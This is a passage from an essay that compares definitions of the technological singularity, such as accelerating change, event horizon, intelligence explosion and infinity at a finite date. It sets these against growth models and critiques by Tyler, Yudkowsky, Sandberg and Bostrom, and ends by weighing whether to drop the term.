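| Accelerating change | No | Yes | Human engineers keep doubling the density of chips |
| Ever faster change (loose sense) | No | Not if larger yearly gains are enough | Technology grows quadratically |
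| Prediction horizon | No | No | A single superintelligence, built by people, makes the future unpredictable |
| Phase transition | No | No | Farming replaces hunting; machines overtake people at a steady pace |
| Complexity disaster | No | Usually, until the crisis | A city's growth speeds up until resources run out |
| Inflexion point | No | Only roughly, at the start | A science run by people passes its fastest period |
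| Infinity at a finite date | No | Yes, singular growth | Human researchers drive Kremer's population model to infinity |

The "runaway" row depends on how quickly the rounds shorten. Suppose each new implant adds one point. If the nth round lasts 1/√n years (1, 0.71, 0.58, 0.5 and so on), intelligence grows roughly quadratically. Progress keeps speeding up but falls further and further behind an exponential. If the length of the nth round is instead proportional to 1/n, growth is roughly exponential.

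In the same row, the implants improve intelligence without AI designing them. Yudkowsky's core claim about an intelligence explosion covers this case, since his example is people who use brain–computer interfaces to design better ones, but Good's mechanism requires machines that design machines. The two uses of "intelligence explosion" therefore differ on whether RSI is required.

Chalmers's strict sense is narrower than the last row because it requires infinite speed and intelligence, while the growth models require only infinite technology. It is hard to see how anyone could approach such a singularity without machines that improve machines, but his definition does not specify how the infinities come about.

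The inflexion-point definition gives the oddest results. Growth on an S-shaped logistic curve is nearly exponential at first, but the percentage growth rate falls throughout, and by the inflexion point it is half of what it was at the start. Sandberg mentions D. J. LePoire's attempt to fit such curves to the history of physics, which put the midpoint in 1925. If that is right, this definition places the singularity in physics before the first electronic computer was built.

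The phase-transition definition also allows past singularities. Sandberg notes that Hanson's growth model is unusual because it has several singularities, including the shifts to farming and to industry.

### Exponential curves have no special date

Only two rows of the table clearly require exponential or faster growth. Exponential growth also has a problem as a definition. The critic Tim Tyler notes in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that every part of an exponential curve looks like every other part, so no point on it is singular.

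The point where an exponential curve appears to bend upwards depends on the length of the chart. If a quantity doubles every year, it rises above a tenth of the chart's height after 16.7 years on a 20-year chart and after 36.7 years on a 40-year chart. If the singularity were defined as this bend, extending the chart would move its date later.

A definition based on exponential growth therefore also needs a threshold, such as the point when computers match the human brain. The threshold then mostly determines what counts as the singularity, because the same event would occur if machines reached it through linear growth.

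Singular growth does specify a date, which may be why mathematically minded writers prefer it, although almost none of them expect the curve to hold until then. Sandberg suggests that the exception may be the physicist Frank Tipler, who theorizes that a collapsing universe would reach an infinite state of information at its final moment.

### Usage in 2026

Writers still use the word "singularity" in incompatible ways. Genewein and colleagues note that it is popularly used for any rapid AI take-off, but say that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. This is slightly too narrow, since other curves, such as one of Moravec's, also go to infinity on a finite date. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to meet friction long before that date and follow an S-shaped curve.

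Other authors use "singularity" to mean the point where a growth model reaches infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses a standard growth model of AI research to examine how uncertain the date of that point is. The date is sensitive to small changes in the growth exponent. With the same starting speed as in the earlier examples, the singularity is 2.9 years away if the exponent is 1.5 and 5.8 years away if it is 1.25. The paper notes that the model's original developers regarded the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

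*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses "technological singularity" for technology that becomes infinite in finite time. Its main definition of a software intelligence explosion instead requires that AI progress eventually raise the growth rate at a sustained proportional rate. The two always occur together in the paper's model, but they need not in general. Suppose technology grows 10 percent in the first year, and AI progress raises the growth rate itself by a tenth every year. This meets the main definition, and after 50 years technology is growing more than twelvefold a year, but it is still finite on every date.

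These differences affect what a forecast means. When Davidson and colleagues report a simulation that produces a singularity within six years, they mean that a curve goes to infinity within that time. Vinge's event could come well before then, if machines surpass people while the curve is still low. It might also never come, if the infinite quantity is software efficiency and the software never becomes smarter than a person.

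Ord's example of enormous gains shows the opposite mismatch. It never meets the mathematical definition of a singularity, but a person living through the first two years might think one had occurred.

### Can a loose definition predict anything?

A definition that requires neither RSI nor exponential growth may seem to have too little content. Yudkowsky complains that many definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. His example is an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, which defined the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest. He asks what would make that moment interesting, apart from its definition. He thinks a school of thought needs an internal structure of argument.

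The same complaint applies to the definition of the singularity as superhuman intelligence. That definition alone doesn't specify whether a second machine will follow the first within a week or a century, or whether the machine will cure diseases.

A thin definition of the Singularity can make a theory about it easier to refute, because predictions then come from separate claims that people can test. Vinge claims that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. If superhuman machines arrive and progress stays slow, he was wrong. But if rapid progress is part of the definition, his supporters can avoid that conclusion by saying that the Singularity hasn't happened yet.

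This reply works only if people can tell when the event has happened, and some definitions don't make that possible. Tyler quotes Kurzweil's prediction that technological change will be so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life, and answers that this has already happened. The phase-transition definition has the same weakness unless it specifies how large the reorganisation has to be.

The meaning of "superhuman intelligence" isn't perfectly clear either. Tyler argues that machines will overtake people gradually, because people differ widely in intelligence and machines are good at different things. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list fit this description. AI has constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and has found and patched nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, but they think many other cognitive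 tasks may still require people. In 1993, Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test, but he didn't conclude that the Singularity had arrived.

A demanding threshold, such as Good's or Chalmers's, reduces the problem, because few people would dispute that a machine that met it was superhuman. These two thresholds may be too high to serve as a warning, however, since a machine could be dangerous long before it met either. Some vagueness about the date is tolerable, just as historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began without doubting that it took place.

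Unpredictability is a weaker basis for a definition. The strong event-horizon claim rests on the idea that you could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves only if you played as well as it does. But a weak player who can't predict its moves can still predict that it will win. Tyler adds that some things are unpredictable over a few seconds and others are predictable over billions of years, so there is no single date at which prediction fails. Vinge's 2005 wording, that what comes afterwards is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", avoids these objections because it treats predictability as a matter of degree.

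### Can a mechanism settle too much?

A definition of the singularity that includes a mechanism has a fault: it makes the mechanism a requirement by definition. The singularity in Chalmers's core sense requires recursive self-improvement (RSI) only because he chose to use the word that way, so nobody could discover the requirement by studying AI.

Two companies could build identical superintelligent machines in the same year, one relying entirely on human researchers and the other on a long series of AI systems that improved each other. Only the second company would have caused a singularity in the core sense. But people who live with the machines and worry about controlling them would see little reason to treat the two cases so differently.

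Someone who prefers the core sense can reply that naming a mechanism makes a definition useful. A nuclear explosion is defined by its cause, which explains why it releases so much energy and what equipment can detect it. Likewise, defining the singularity by recursion directs attention to how much AI contributes to AI research, how large each gain is and how long each round of improvement takes. In the example, those measurements could have given the public some warning about the second company but not about the first.

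This is a good defence of having a word for the mechanism, as long as there is another word for the outcome. Chalmers calls the outcome AI++, his term for superintelligence. He concludes that there will be AI++, and that conclusion doesn't refer to recursion. Whether recursion will lead to AI++ is then a question of fact. Writers who use "singularity" for both the process and the result can't state that question clearly.

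Assumptions about growth can settle a factual question in the same way. Sandberg describes a paper by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen on the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is knowledge. They call a path of knowledge "plausible" only if it doesn't reach infinity at a finite future date or start from zero at a finite past date. The first condition rules out every p above 1. The second rules out every p below 1; if p = 0, for example, a level of 10 that rises by 1 a year was zero ten years ago. Only p = 1 remains, so they conclude that knowledge must grow exponentially.

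The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on one equation holding for all time. Sandberg considers that assumption unwarranted for such a simplified model.

Defining a singularity as an infinity also practically guarantees that none will ever happen, however much AI changes the world, because infinite technology is almost certainly impossible. Sandberg's best defence of models with an infinity is a comparison with physics. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which show where the theories stop applying. Physicists still trust the theories elsewhere because they fit the observations. A singularity in a growth model may similarly indicate that some factor outside the model is about to become important. This is a reason to reserve the word for a feature of the model rather than apply it to a date in history.

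### Dropping the word

Several writers would rather abandon the term. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) says that people have used it in many different senses and that it has acquired an "almost millenarian" aura of technological utopia. He uses "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead. He also does not rely on the historical growth charts that often accompany the term, because he thinks there are stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously. Tyler objects that "singularity" misleadingly suggests either something infinite or something that happens only once. According to AISafety.info, the AI alignment community no longer uses the term much.

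The terms proposed to replace "singularity" are ambiguous too. Tyler recommends Good's "intelligence explosion", but he believes the explosion has been going on for a long time, because machines already help design machines. Yudkowsky uses the same phrase for a sudden surge that hasn't happened yet, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses it for capabilities that reach infinity. According to AISafety.info, the meanings of related terms, including "takeoff" and "FOOM" (a nickname for a hard takeoff), overlap and shift. It notes that a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast, and that the researcher Paul Christiano expects both a "slow takeoff" and hyperbolic growth.

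"Superintelligence" is the most useful of the replacements for Vinge's purposes, because it names an outcome without specifying a cause or a growth curve. It doesn't replace "singularity" in the growth models, where the word means the exact point in time at which the equations give an infinite value. A model can reach that point without superintelligence existing, and superintelligence can appear while every growth curve is finite.
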